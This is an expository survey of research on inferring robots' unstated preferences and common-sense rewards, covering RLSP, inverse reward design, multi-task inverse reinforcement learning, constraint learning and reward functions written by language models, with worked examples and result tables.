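Suppose Alice has three equally short routes across the room, one of which goes through the vase. If she does not care about vases, she takes each route a third of the time. She can then make two crossings in nine equally likely ways, four of which avoid the vase, so the probability that it is still whole is 4/9. If she cares enough to take the bad route only 1% of the time, the probability is about 98%. After ten crossings the figures are about 2% and 90%, so a whole vase is strong evidence that she cares. The carpet gives no such evidence, because it looks the same whether or not she walked on it.

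RLSP searches for the weights that make the observed state most likely, while a prior keeps them from becoming extreme. It then adds them to the weights of the stated reward:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_stated

A robot that optimized only the inferred reward would usually leave everything as it is, because the observed state scores highly under that reward. The designer still has to choose λ, which sets the weight given to the stated task.

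### Five test environments

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three alternatives: the stated reward alone, a penalty for any change in the features, and relative reachability. They used five small grid environments, one of which had an easy and a hard version. The table shows which methods produced the desired behaviour when the robot's algorithm was given Alice's true starting position.

| Environment | Stated reward alone | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
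|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple picking | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, easy version | Yes | With a small penalty | With a small penalty | Yes |
| Batteries, hard version | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The first environment is the earlier room with the vase and the purple door. The second adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalized for any changed feature breaks the train immediately, because this stops the train's position from changing. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, since no preference about it would help explain the observed state.

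The apple environment has no stated reward. The robot finds two apples in a basket near some trees, infers that Alice collects apples, and picks more. Neither penalty can produce this behaviour, because both only discourage change.

The battery environment includes a side effect that people want. The train stops after ten steps unless somebody gives it a new battery, and the supply of batteries never refills. Alice began with two batteries, and the robot finds one left and the train running. In the hard version, the stated reward covers only the purple door. Both penalties discourage the robot from using the last battery, so the train stops. RLSP infers that Alice values a running train, and the robot delivers the battery. The evidence is somewhat ambiguous, because Alice would have left almost the same evidence if she disliked batteries, but either preference leads to the right action here.

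RLSP fails when the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken. She never had to avoid it, so its survival is no evidence about her preferences, and the robot walks through it. Both penalties protect this vase. RLSP also protects it when Alice's starting position is unknown and the algorithm treats every position as equally likely, because some of her possible routes then lead past the vase.

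The algorithm also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, the evidence is weak and the robot mostly follows the stated reward. If it is too long, the robot still infers the right prohibitions, since the vase appears to have survived even longer. But the evidence that Alice wants a task done becomes weaker, because somebody who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples very much.

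Some preferences leave no trace that this method can use. For example, Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did nothing to put it there. The state of a room can also give a wrong impression of what its owner wants. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) mention a man whose room is messy only because he is too busy to clean it.

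### Simulating the past without listing every state

RLSP requires a complete description of how the environment behaves, a list of all its states, and features written by hand. Lindner and colleagues replaced most of this with neural networks in a version called Deep RLSP. One network learns features by compressing states into a few numbers and reconstructing them. Two others learn to run time backwards: given a state, one proposes the action that came before it, and the other proposes the state in which the person took that action. The algorithm then improves its estimate of the reward by repeating three steps:

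1. It simulates backwards from the observed state and adds up the features along the way.
2. It simulates forwards from the point it reached, using a policy trained on the current estimate of the reward.
3. It raises the weights of features that were more common in the backward run and lowers the weights of those more common in the forward run.

If the current estimate gives broken vases a higher reward than whole ones, the vase breaks in the forward run but stays whole in the backward run, which starts from a whole vase. The update therefore lowers the reward for breaking it.

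This only partly removes the need for known dynamics. The programmer no longer has to supply a table of transition probabilities, but the algorithm still uses a simulator for the forward runs and for correcting errors in its learned models.

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies in a physics engine. They trained a policy on a known reward, took a few states from its behaviour, and gave Deep RLSP only those states. With ten states from a running two-legged "cheetah", the new policy scored 6,917 on the original reward, about half the first policy's 13,236. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though it sometimes fell. That state included the speed of each joint, which a photograph would not show.

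A simpler method, which rewarded the cheetah for staying close to the average features of the given states, did about as well as simulating the past at running forwards and much better at running backwards. It failed to reproduce the balancing, so simulating the past seems to matter more for complex skills.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent can infer unstated household preferences. The states came from trained policies instead of people, and none of the tests with simulated bodies involved a side effect. The researchers also reran the earlier grid environments, and Deep RLSP succeeded in every one where the original had. For those runs they went back to the hand-written features, because a network can't recognize that being a door makes a particular square important.

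### The written reward as evidence

Even a flawed reward contains information about what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as an observation to interpret in light of the environments the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in those training environments:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

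V is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. β measures how reliable the designer is. When β is zero, the written reward carries no information, and when it is high, the designer almost always picks one of the best available rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the set of rewards a designer might write can differ from the set the designer might want, so the designer may want something for which the written reward has no term.

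In the main example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later comes to a patch of lava, which she never considered. On her maps, the robot would have behaved the same way whether the reward had a heavy penalty for lava or a bonus for it. The robot can therefore trust the weights she wrote for dirt and grass, but not the one for lava.

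A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it. Suppose a detour returns 2, while the direct route returns 6 plus the reward for crossing two squares of lava. If the reward for each square is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the direct route returns −14, 6 or 26. The average is 6, so a robot that maximises the average takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, so it compares −14 with 2 and takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the option of favouring actions whose reward varies little across the possible true rewards.

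In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots often crossed the lava when they followed the written reward literally, while robots using inverse reward design reliably avoided it when they had a sensor reading for each type of terrain. They also did well with 50 raw measurements per square and no lava indicator. Results were much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

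The robot is cautious about anything new, whether good or bad. If the unfamiliar squares were worth 10 each, the robot in the example would get a return of 2 instead of 26. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they expect robots will need to ask the designer about such cases.

The method assumes, as Krakovna and colleagues note, that the written reward is correct for the training environment, which is a more serious weakness for common sense. If Alice's test room contained a vase and she didn't notice the robot breaking it, the method would count the breakage as behaviour she approved of. RLSP could infer from the same room that breaking the vase is unwanted, if somebody had been walking around it before the robot arrived.

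### Designing one reward per environment

The same reasoning can make rewards easier to write. Designers usually look for a single reward that works in all their test environments, and a change that fixes one room often spoils another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then infer one that explains them all:

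P(θ | all written rewards) ∝ P(θ) × P(reward 1 | θ, room 1) × … × P(reward N | θ, room N)

For the earlier rooms with detours of 8 and 12 steps, a designer might write a delivery reward of 10 and a vase penalty of 5 in the first, and 15 and 9 in the second. Averaging these would give 12.5 and 7, which fails in the second room because going through the vase returns 1.5 and the detour returns 0.5. The agent instead looks for a reward that makes the detour the best plan in both rooms. This requires a delivery reward above 12 and a penalty above 8, the same thresholds found earlier for the longer detour.

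Ratner and colleagues tested the approach with people recruited online, who set the weights with sliders. Thirty worked on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing a single reward for all of them. In environments the participants had not seen, it also led to 69.8% less regret, which is the true reward lost by not following the best plan.

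Follow-up experiments in grid worlds varied the difficulty, the number of environments and the mix of terrain. Separate design helped less there, reducing time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%. These results are probably the better guide to what designers can expect, because they cover a wider range of problems. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. When every environment contained all five, it did about as well as the usual method, since the designer had to balance all of them at once anyway. It clearly saved time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

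The robots were simulated, as in all the other experiments on inferring preferences described here. Participants also had an easier job than a real designer, because the researchers showed them the path the robot should take and gave them a slider for every feature that mattered, so they didn't have to remember features such as the vase themselves.

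## Can a common-sense reward be learned once and reused across tasks?

A designer who wrote or inferred a household robot's background preferences separately for each chore would repeat most of the work. Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 that an agent should instead learn a penalty for side effects by training on many tasks, and keep that penalty when its task changes. They argued that side effects may be more similar across tasks than goals are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, and even a robot that controls a factory will probably need to avoid knocking over similar objects.

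Amodei and colleagues suggested training the side-effect part of the objective with its own parameters, so that a designer could replace the task part and keep the rest. Similarly, some agents already carried a learned model of how the world behaves from one task to the next, but not their estimates of how valuable each state was. Amodei and colleagues also hoped that a penalty known to produce safe behaviour on one task would be easier to certify for another.

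The proposal left open how a program could tell the common-sense reward from the task reward. Later researchers have mostly tried to do this using demonstrations. For example, if someone carries boxes, waters plants and mops floors without ever breaking a vase, that suggests that avoiding broken vases is common sense rather than part of any one task.

### Why the split is ambiguous

Suppose a program already knows the total reward for every chore and only has to divide each total into a task reward R_t and a common-sense reward R_cs. For any function h of the state and action,

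[R_t(s, a) − h(s, a)] + [R_cs(s, a) + h(s, a)] = R_t(s, a) + R_cs(s, a)

Adding any function h to the shared reward and subtracting it from every task-specific reward leaves each task's total reward unchanged. This is true for any number of tasks, so data on more tasks cannot rule out any choice of h.

In the table below, breaking a vase carries a penalty of 5 in every chore the program was trained on. The owner then writes a reward for a new chore without mentioning vases and adds the shared part of the reward learned from the earlier chores.

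| Vase term in the shared part | Vase term in each known task part | Total in the known chores | Total in the new chore |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| −20 | 15 | −5 | −20 |

All three splits fit the known chores perfectly. But if the program puts nothing about vases in the shared part, the robot will break them during the new chore, and if it puts −20 there, the robot will be far too cautious. Nobody would notice either error before reusing the shared part. To choose between the splits, the program needs another assumption about one of the parts.

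### Fixing the task rewards in advance

Glazer and colleagues assume that the designer has already written the task rewards. This fixes R_t, so a program can no longer move h between R_t and R_cs, and only R_cs is unknown. Their method, MT-CSIRL, infers R_cs from experts who do several tasks.

The method extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which an agent trains against a program called a discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert instead of the agent, and the agent earns more reward for steps that look like the expert's. In MT-CSIRL, each task has its own policy π_t, but all the tasks share one neural network f, which represents the common-sense reward. The discriminator's estimate for a step in task t is

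D = exp(f + R_t) / (exp(f + R_t) + π_t(a | s))

For example, suppose that in some state the expert moves slowly 90% of the time and the agent only 50%. If the discriminator receives equally many steps from each, the correct estimate is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64, for a slow step and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, for a fast one. The formula gives these values when f + R_t equals log 0.9 for the slow step and log 0.1 for the fast one. If the task reward is the same for both steps, f must be about 2.2 higher for the slow one. f therefore comes to reward whatever the experts do that the task rewards do not explain.

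Training goes through the tasks in turn and repeats three steps for each:

1. The task's current policy attempts the task, and the program records what it does.
2. The program adjusts f so that the discriminator separates these steps better from the expert's.
3. The policy trains on the reward R_t + α·f.

The weight α is R_t / R_max, where R_max is the largest possible task reward. An agent that earns a tenth of the maximum task reward on a step therefore receives only a tenth of f, and this share grows as the agent gets better at the task. Glazer and colleagues found that agents did worse at the task when they trained on f at full strength from the start, probably because f begins with random values. A new agent that reuses the finished f trains on the unweighted sum R_t + f.

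The drawback of this assumption is that f also compensates for any mistakes in the task rewards. If the reward for mopping omits the corners of the room, the expert still mops them, so f has to account for that behaviour. Training on other chores will counteract an omission that affects only mopping. But if every task reward omits the same thing, such as putting tools away at the end, the common-sense reward will include it.

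### What transferred between simulated tasks

Glazer and colleagues tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing the button on a coffee machine. Meta-World has no common-sense rewards, so they invented two. One rewarded the arm for moving its gripper at a speed of 0.8, and the other for keeping the size of its actions (the sum of their absolute values) at 3. The experts were agents trained on the task reward plus one of these two.

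They first applied the method to a single task, using 60,000 recorded attempts. The agent that trained alongside the discriminator learned to move at the right speed, but a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even though the task and target position were identical. The correlation between the learned speed reward and the true one was only 0.18.

This failure is easy to miss because most research on inverse reinforcement learning evaluates the agent and treats the reward as a by-product. It probably happens because the discriminator only has to detect the remaining differences between the expert and the current agent. Few are left by the end of training, so the final reward may be a poor guide for a new agent, which repeats the mistakes the first agent made early on.

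Next, for each of five tasks, the researchers trained experts on five versions, such as closing drawers in five different places. New agents came fairly close to the desired behaviour on new versions of the same task, reaching 82% to 93% of the target speed. On other tasks they reached only 20% to 50%. For action size, the figures were 90% to 92% on the same task and 43% to 63% on others.

In the final experiment, an agent trained without any common-sense term reached 40% of the target speed and 52% of the target action size. The test tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a reward learned from one task seems to have contributed almost nothing to another. This is surprising for the action-size reward, which doesn't depend on the state and so should have been the easiest to transfer.

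In the final experiment, the experts came from six tasks with five versions each, and the new agents trained on a task outside that set. The table also includes results for AIRL applied to each task's whole reward, without a separate common-sense part.

| Agent on the unseen task | Speed (target 0.8) | Success at the task | Action size (target 3) | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with the true reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
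| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| AIRL on several tasks | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |
| MT-CSIRL | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |

The learned reward closed about three quarters of the gap in speed and 86% of the gap in action size, with almost no drop in task success. On the unseen task, its correlation with the true reward was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. AIRL did badly even though it also received demonstrations of the test task, which suggests that much of the learned reward's advantage came from separating out the known task rewards.

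So a shared reward term can be learned once and reused, at least for tasks that use the same robot arm. But a target speed is an unusually easy kind of common sense to learn. It applies on every step and in every state, so each of the many thousands of recorded attempts contains a lot of evidence about it. A rule about vases matters on only a few steps, and careful experts never show what happens when someone breaks the rule. The researchers also chose tasks on which the learning algorithm was already known to do well, so their experiments don't show whether the method could learn to protect furniture, the original example.

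### Splitting rewards that are already known

Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, resolve the ambiguity without asking for separate task rewards. Their method, GRID, starts from a group of agents with different goals and a record of the total reward each agent received at each step. It then trains two networks. The general network R_g(s, a) is the same for every agent, while the specific network R_s(s, a, ω) also receives ω, a short list of numbers that identifies the agent. Training reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

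- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between R_g + R_s and the recorded reward. It keeps the total correct.
- The embedding loss measures how badly a third network recovers ω from the state, the action and the predicted total. It pushes the specific part to reflect what distinguishes one agent from another.
- The emphasis loss is −exp(R_g) / (exp(R_g) + exp(R_s)). It falls as the general part grows relative to the specific part.

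Chang and colleagues also make the specific network much smaller than the general one, so that it can represent only simple functions. This size limit and the emphasis loss together build in the assumption that most of the reward is shared and that individual differences are simple.

The researchers illustrate the idea with three reward functions of a single number x: cos x + x, cos x, and cos x − x. GRID put the cosine, shifted by a constant, in the general part and the three straight lines in the specific parts. The general network had layers of 1,024 units, and the specific network had layers of 4. When the researchers made the specific network as large as the general one and removed the emphasis loss, the general reward became zero everywhere, because the specific network could reproduce all three reward functions by itself. When they restored the emphasis loss but kept the large specific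 network, parts of the cosine appeared in both the general and specific parts.

A small network still leaves some ambiguity. The same three totals also result from a general reward of cos x + x and specific rewards of 0, −x and −2x, which are just as simple. GRID may have found the more natural split because the three lines average to zero. If the totals had been cos x + x, cos x + 2x and cos x + 3x, even the right split would be unclear, since all three agents are rewarded for a large x but to different degrees.

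The emphasis loss depends only on R_g − R_s, so adding a constant to the general part and subtracting it from the specific part reduces this loss without changing the total. Chang and colleagues point out that such a constant can make an agent prolong an episode or end it early, like the per-step bonuses and penalties discussed earlier. They therefore rescale the general reward to the range −1 to 1 before training an agent on it. Rescaling makes the reward usable but discards its original size, so a designer who wanted to add it to a new task reward would have to choose a weight again.

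GRID also separated a safety rule from individual goals in a simplified, 8-by-8 version of the survival game Crafter. One agent earned reward for wood, one for stone and one for diamonds, and all three lost reward for stepping on lava. GRID put the lava penalty in the general part of the reward and the reward for each resource in the specific part for the agent that earned it.

This is closer to a rule about vases than a target speed is, but GRID was given much more information than a program that watches experts. Its data came from agents at every stage of training, including beginners, and gave the reward for each step. The rewards therefore already included the penalty for lava, and GRID only had to recognise that all three agents shared it. Chang and colleagues suggest that inverse reinforcement learning could estimate the rewards when they are unknown, but errors in those estimates could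 then affect the split.

### A general reward for driving

Chang and colleagues' largest test used a simulated four-lane road. Three drivers earned reward for high speed and lost reward for crashing, and each preferred a different one of the first three lanes. The researchers compared an agent trained on GRID's general reward with two agents trained on the drivers' demonstrations, one using AIRL and the other using behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state.

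They then gave each agent a preference for the fourth lane and trained it further, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. They withheld the rewards for speed and safety during this stage to see whether the agents would keep driving well without them. The table also includes an agent that had specialised in the first lane before this training, and one trained from scratch on the full true reward.

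| Agent | Steps per episode before further training | Steps per episode afterwards | Time in the fourth lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 37.9 | 37.9 | 34.9% |
| Behavioural cloning | 31.7 | 32.0 | 27.2% |
| AIRL | 30.4 | 26.0 | 18.8% |
| First-lane specialist | – | 34.9 | 30.2% |
| From scratch | – | 23.7 | 23.2% |

GRID's agent had longer episodes than the original drivers, who averaged 33.0 steps. Before the further training, it also spread its time more evenly across the lanes. The two agents trained on demonstrations spent more than 36% of their time in the second lane, the middle of the three lanes the drivers preferred.

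But after the further training, the first-lane specialist's average reward for speed and safety was 34.0, compared with 34.9 for GRID's agent, a difference well within the margin of error. Much of the benefit may therefore come from starting with any competent driver. Cars that avoid crashing also get higher figures in the last column, because it divides the time in the fourth lane by the length of the longest possible episode. As a share of the steps each car drove, time in the fourth lane was 36.8% for GRID's agent, 34.0% for behavioural cloning and 39.2% for the agent that learned from scratch.

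The comparison is also uneven because GRID was given the reward for every step, while the first two methods had only demonstrations. A fairer baseline would fit a separate reward to each driver and average the three. In the cosine example, that average is exactly cos x. On the road, it would contain the full rewards for speed and safety but only a third of each small lane bonus. Chang and colleagues did not test this baseline, so it is unclear how much GRID's more complicated training adds.

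### Learning shared limits

Shared background rules can also be constraints. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of learning a constraint that holds across tasks. Its example is a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident, wherever the car is going.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, assume known task rewards, as Glazer and colleagues do. They look for behaviour that the expert avoided even though it would have earned more reward. In the room with the 8-step detour, going straight returned 6 before any penalty and the detour returned 2. An expert who takes the detour gives up 4, so something on the straight path is probably forbidden. The algorithm alternates between training an agent to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows and changing the constraint to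 penalise whatever this agent does more than the expert does.

One task is rarely enough to identify the rule. The expert in the example might be avoiding the vase, the patch of floor under it, or the whole middle of the room. Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but the experts treated them as solid. From demonstrations of one route, the algorithm inferred so many false walls that the robot could not have completed more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each of the ten routes and combining the results also failed. The algorithm approximately recovered the maze when one constraint had to fit all ten routes at once.

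In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) learn constraints without knowing the task rewards. They summarise each demonstrator's behaviour by the average totals of given features, such as time spent close to other cars. A constraint limits these averages, so any mixture of safe behaviours is also safe. Their algorithm therefore allows every policy whose averages lie between those of the demonstrators and forbids all others.

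This guarantees safety as long as the demonstrations are safe and the features cover what matters, but it can be very restrictive. If one driver spends 2 seconds per trip close to another car and a second driver spends 6, the algorithm allows anything from 2 to 6 seconds. It forbids 0 seconds, because nothing in the data indicates that less is better.

Lindner and colleagues also proved that two experts can obey the same constraint even though no single penalty, added to both of their task rewards, explains what they do. The earlier limit of 0.1 broken vases per delivery is an example, because a robot will mix the two routes only if the penalty is exactly 4. If the owner doubles every number in the task reward for urgent deliveries, the best policy under the limit stays the same, but the required penalty becomes 8. An absolute ban on breaking vases can use one penalty for both kinds of delivery,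 because any value above 8 enforces it if the robot never slips. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling their learned constraint separately for each task.

The size of the penalty also seemed to matter in practice. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars that turned left or right at a junction, then trained an agent to go straight. Their method produced safe driving. With about 200 demonstrations it also earned high reward, although the agent sometimes had to wait at the junction because the search found no permitted way across. Agents with a shared penalty from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. They broke the rules considerably more often on the new task, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

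Kim and colleagues object that the approach only lets an agent replay what the experts did, and may therefore do very badly on new tasks. The junction test is partial evidence against this, since no demonstrator had gone straight. But going straight through a junction is similar to turning at it, and the objection would be stronger for a task whose feature averages were far from any in the demonstrations.

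### Related tasks as contrast

Demonstrations of other tasks can help an agent without yielding a reusable reward. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, also divide a reward into two parts, but neither part is a common-sense reward. The total reward for a step is

d(s_t, a_t) + λ · [p(s_t) − p(s_t₊₁)]

Here d estimates whether the step comes from an expert at the new task, and p estimates how far a state is from anything the expert would visit. The second part rewards the agent for getting closer to the expert's behaviour. It is similar to potential-based shaping, so it mainly guides learning, and the first part has to define the task.

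Liu and Zhang train d with a few demonstrations of the new task and many of related ones. They use steps by experts at the other tasks as examples of what does *not* belong to the new task. For common sense, this is nearly the opposite of what MT-CSIRL does. If every expert handles a vase carefully, careful handling does not distinguish one task's expert from another's. The agent's own clumsy steps also count as negative examples, so d can still learn to favour care from those, but not from comparisons between the tasks.

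The method works well for its purpose, learning a new task from 2 to 25 demonstrations. Its success rate averaged 81.2% across nine simulated tasks, 24.7 percentage points above the best of nine other methods on each task. But Liu and Zhang acknowledge that the finished reward cannot train a new policy from scratch, because the reward and the policy develop together. Glazer and colleagues found the same weakness in a reward learned from one task.

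### How much variety is enough?

Demonstrations of several tasks clearly helped in some of these experiments, but the results give only a rough idea of how much variety is needed. In Glazer and colleagues' experiments, five versions of one task were too few, but six different tasks were enough to learn a target speed. Kim and colleagues used ten routes to recover one maze. Liu and Zhang's agents got better at stacking blocks when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but not when it rose to eight. Extra tasks made hardly any difference on a lever-pulling task. Agents learning to lock a door also improved as the number of demonstrations of that new task rose from 5 to 25.

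Kim and colleagues' theory is more demanding, requiring a different expert for every combination of state and action to identify a constraint exactly. A robot with five actions in the earlier room of 40 states would need 200 experts. Each expert must also give up some reward because of the constraint, since an expert who never wanted to cross the middle of the room reveals nothing about the vase there. Kim and colleagues consider exact identification too strict a goal for realistic problems. If the training tasks are a random sample of the tasks the agent will face, far fewer experts can be enough to make the agent about as safe as the experts on average, though not necessarily on an unusual task.

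Pooling the data also reduces what each demonstrator has to cover. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that many agents' rewards are mixtures of a few underlying rewards, so an agent need not visit every part of the environment as long as others do. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task fixed and varies how the environment responds to actions. Its algorithm first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then chooses where further demonstrations would most reduce its uncertainty. This significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward that transferred.

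### Shared habits that are not norms

All these methods treat whatever the demonstrators have in common as worth copying. Chang and colleagues defend this by arguing that behaviours are universal because they reflect competence, safety and the norms of an environment, as when every pedestrian obeys the signal at a crossing. But people can also share a habit that nobody would want a robot to adopt. For example, everyone in an office might still walk around a patch of floor where a bucket stood last month, adding a few steps to every errand.

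Kim and colleagues' method would probably learn to forbid that patch. Training on varied tasks helps keep it from mistaking the quirks of a single route for rules, as the false walls in the maze showed, but the experts detour around the missing bucket in every task. They also give up reward to do so, which the method treats as evidence of a rule, so it can't distinguish the patch of floor from a vase.

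The speed learned in the Meta-World experiments is an example of a shared habit. The drawer and button tasks gave no reason to prefer a speed of 0.8 to 0.32, and agents without the common-sense term completed the unseen task every time. MT-CSIRL learned the speed because all the experts had it. This is good evidence that a program can extract a shared way of behaving from different tasks, but it doesn't test whether a program can distinguish a norm from a habit.

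GRID is less likely to learn habits because it starts from known rewards. If no agent earned reward for walking around the patch, that behaviour would not enter the general reward. But a goal that all the agents happen to share does enter it. The three simulated drivers all earned reward for high speed, so GRID's general reward encourages driving fast, whereas in Lindner and colleagues' simulator, speed limits were among the shared rules that a safe driver had to obey. The researchers' choice of rewards and rules determined whether driving fast counted as common sense or as a violation of it. GRID would also learn habits if its rewards came from inverse reinforcement learning, because that method explains behaviour by assuming that it was rewarding.

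Lindner and colleagues' algorithm turns the most habits into rules, because it forbids anything outside the range of what the demonstrators did. This may be acceptable at a busy junction, where an unnecessary restriction does little harm compared with a crash. It would be much more annoying if it kept a household robot from using a new shelf.

Changing the circumstances that produced a habit can help show that it isn't a norm. Demonstrators from another office, who never saw the bucket, would walk straight across the patch. A different floor plan could show that people passed a table on the left only because the door was on that side. But some habits appear in every home and every chore without being norms for a robot. For example, human demonstrators stop to rest, and a robot that copied their breaks would only take longer to finish. To leave out the breaks, a program would need the information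 that people take them because they get tired, which recordings of chores don't contain.

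## Can a language model supply the missing common sense?

People have written a great deal about why they rest or walk around a vase, reasons that recordings of chores don't show. A large language model, a program that learns to predict text from a huge amount of it, can usually list what might go wrong when a robot carries a box past a vase. Researchers have used such models to write the code of a reward function, judge an agent's behavior, or propose safety rules for another program to enforce. In each case, the language model helps train or control a separate policy.

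### Writing the reward code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates the routine in which an engineer writes a reward, trains an agent and revises the reward after seeing the result. The designer supplies a description of the task, the simulator's source code and a fitness function, which is a program that scores a trained policy. The method then repeats three steps:

1. The language model writes several candidate reward functions as code.
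2. A new agent trains on each candidate, and the fitness function scores the result.
3. A program summarises in words how training went with the best candidate, including how each term of the reward changed, and adds the summary to the model's instructions for the next round.

Eureka outputs the best reward from any round. Its original configuration had five rounds of 16 candidates (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *MLREF*), so a search took up to 80 training runs. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) write in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on most of the tasks in its tests. They also say Eureka's main limitation is that a person still has to define good performance by writing the fitness function.

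This limitation matters a great deal for common sense. In the earlier room, where the straight path takes 4 steps and the detour 8, suppose the fitness function counts only deliveries per hour. One candidate reward covers just the delivery. Another also includes a penalty for breaking the vase, which the language model added without being asked. The first produces about twice as many deliveries, so the search keeps it and discards the second, even though the penalty was the right idea.

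Later methods search more efficiently but still have this problem. Liu and colleagues noticed that Eureka rewrites the whole reward in each round and often loses parts that worked. Their method stores each term as a separate module and builds the reward as a weighted sum, much like the hand-written formula. If every new candidate does much worse than the best so far, the method returns to the previous set of modules. On 17 simulated tasks, it outperformed earlier methods by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation.

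The weights depend partly on the language model's assessment of each module and partly on how the module's reward correlates with the agent's task performance during training. As a robot learns to take the straight path, its deliveries improve but it breaks more vases, so a vase penalty would correlate negatively with performance and tend to lose weight. The method would then depend on the language model's assessment to keep the penalty at all.

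Cardenoso and Caarls's method, LEARN-Opt, removes the human fitness function. A language model derives its own measures of success from a description of the system and the objective. The results were comparable to Eureka's or better. The model could now include vases in the measure as well as in the reward, but if it omits them from one, it will probably omit them from the other, since both come from the same description. Cardenoso and Caarls also found that the average candidate reward function fails, so the method needs several runs and a good way to select the best candidate.

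### A robot told to trot

Some preferences are hard to put into a fitness function because they are easier to see than to define. In a trot, a four-legged robot moves diagonally opposite legs together. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is told to trot forward but pulls itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. It earns a high reward for forward motion and its training statistics may look fine, but anybody watching would notice the problem. The example is an illustration rather than a measured trial.

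ROOT therefore adds a model that watches videos of the robot. After each training run, a program renders the videos from several angles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro describes how the robot's behaviour differs from the request. ROOT stores this description with the reward, the policy and the measurements in a tree of past experiments. A language model then plans the next experiment in three roles. In the first, it proposes which earlier reward to go back to and what to change. In the second, it criticises the proposal, and in the third, it writes the final plan.

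Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with Eureka and four other methods. Text2Reward writes reward code and can revise it after human feedback. Language to Rewards translates a description of a movement into reward code. CARD uses a second program to analyse the agent's attempts, and LAPP learns a reward from a language model's preferences between recorded attempts. Every method used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for reasoning and writing code, so the choice of language model does not explain the differences in their results. But LAPP was at a disadvantage because the researchers removed the hand-written reward it normally builds on.

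The table gives two scores for each task. One is a rating of posture and leg coordination, from 1 to 5, by three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The other comes from the simulator: for the first five tasks it is a percentage that mainly reflects whether the feet touch the ground in the right pattern, and for the last two it is speed multiplied by survival.

| Task | ROOT's rating | Best rival's rating | ROOT's measured score | Best rival's measured score |
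|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged Go2, trot | 4.67 | 4.67 (Eureka, CARD) | 86.8% | 79.6% (Eureka) |
| Go2, pace | 4.50 | 4.56 (Eureka) | 78.4% | 77.5% (Text2Reward) |
| Go2, canter | 3.61 | 3.50 (CARD) | 70.5% | 70.8% (LAPP) |
| Ant, sideways like a crab | 4.44 | 3.67 (Language to Rewards) | 47.7% | 65.2% (Text2Reward) |
| Ant, creeping like a spider | 3.89 | 3.89 (LAPP) | 35.5% | 54.4% (LAPP) |
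| One-legged hopper | 3.56 | 3.56 (CARD) | 1.82 | 1.71 (CARD) |
| Two-legged cheetah | 4.33 | 4.33 (three rivals) | 6.99 | 7.08 (Text2Reward) |

ROOT's ratings average 4.14, compared with 3.56 for Language to Rewards, the rival with the highest average. But ROOT beats every rival on only two of the seven tasks, and picking the best rival for each task would give an average of 4.03. ROOT's main advantage is consistency, since its lowest rating was 3.56 and every rival fell to 2.11 or below on at least one task.

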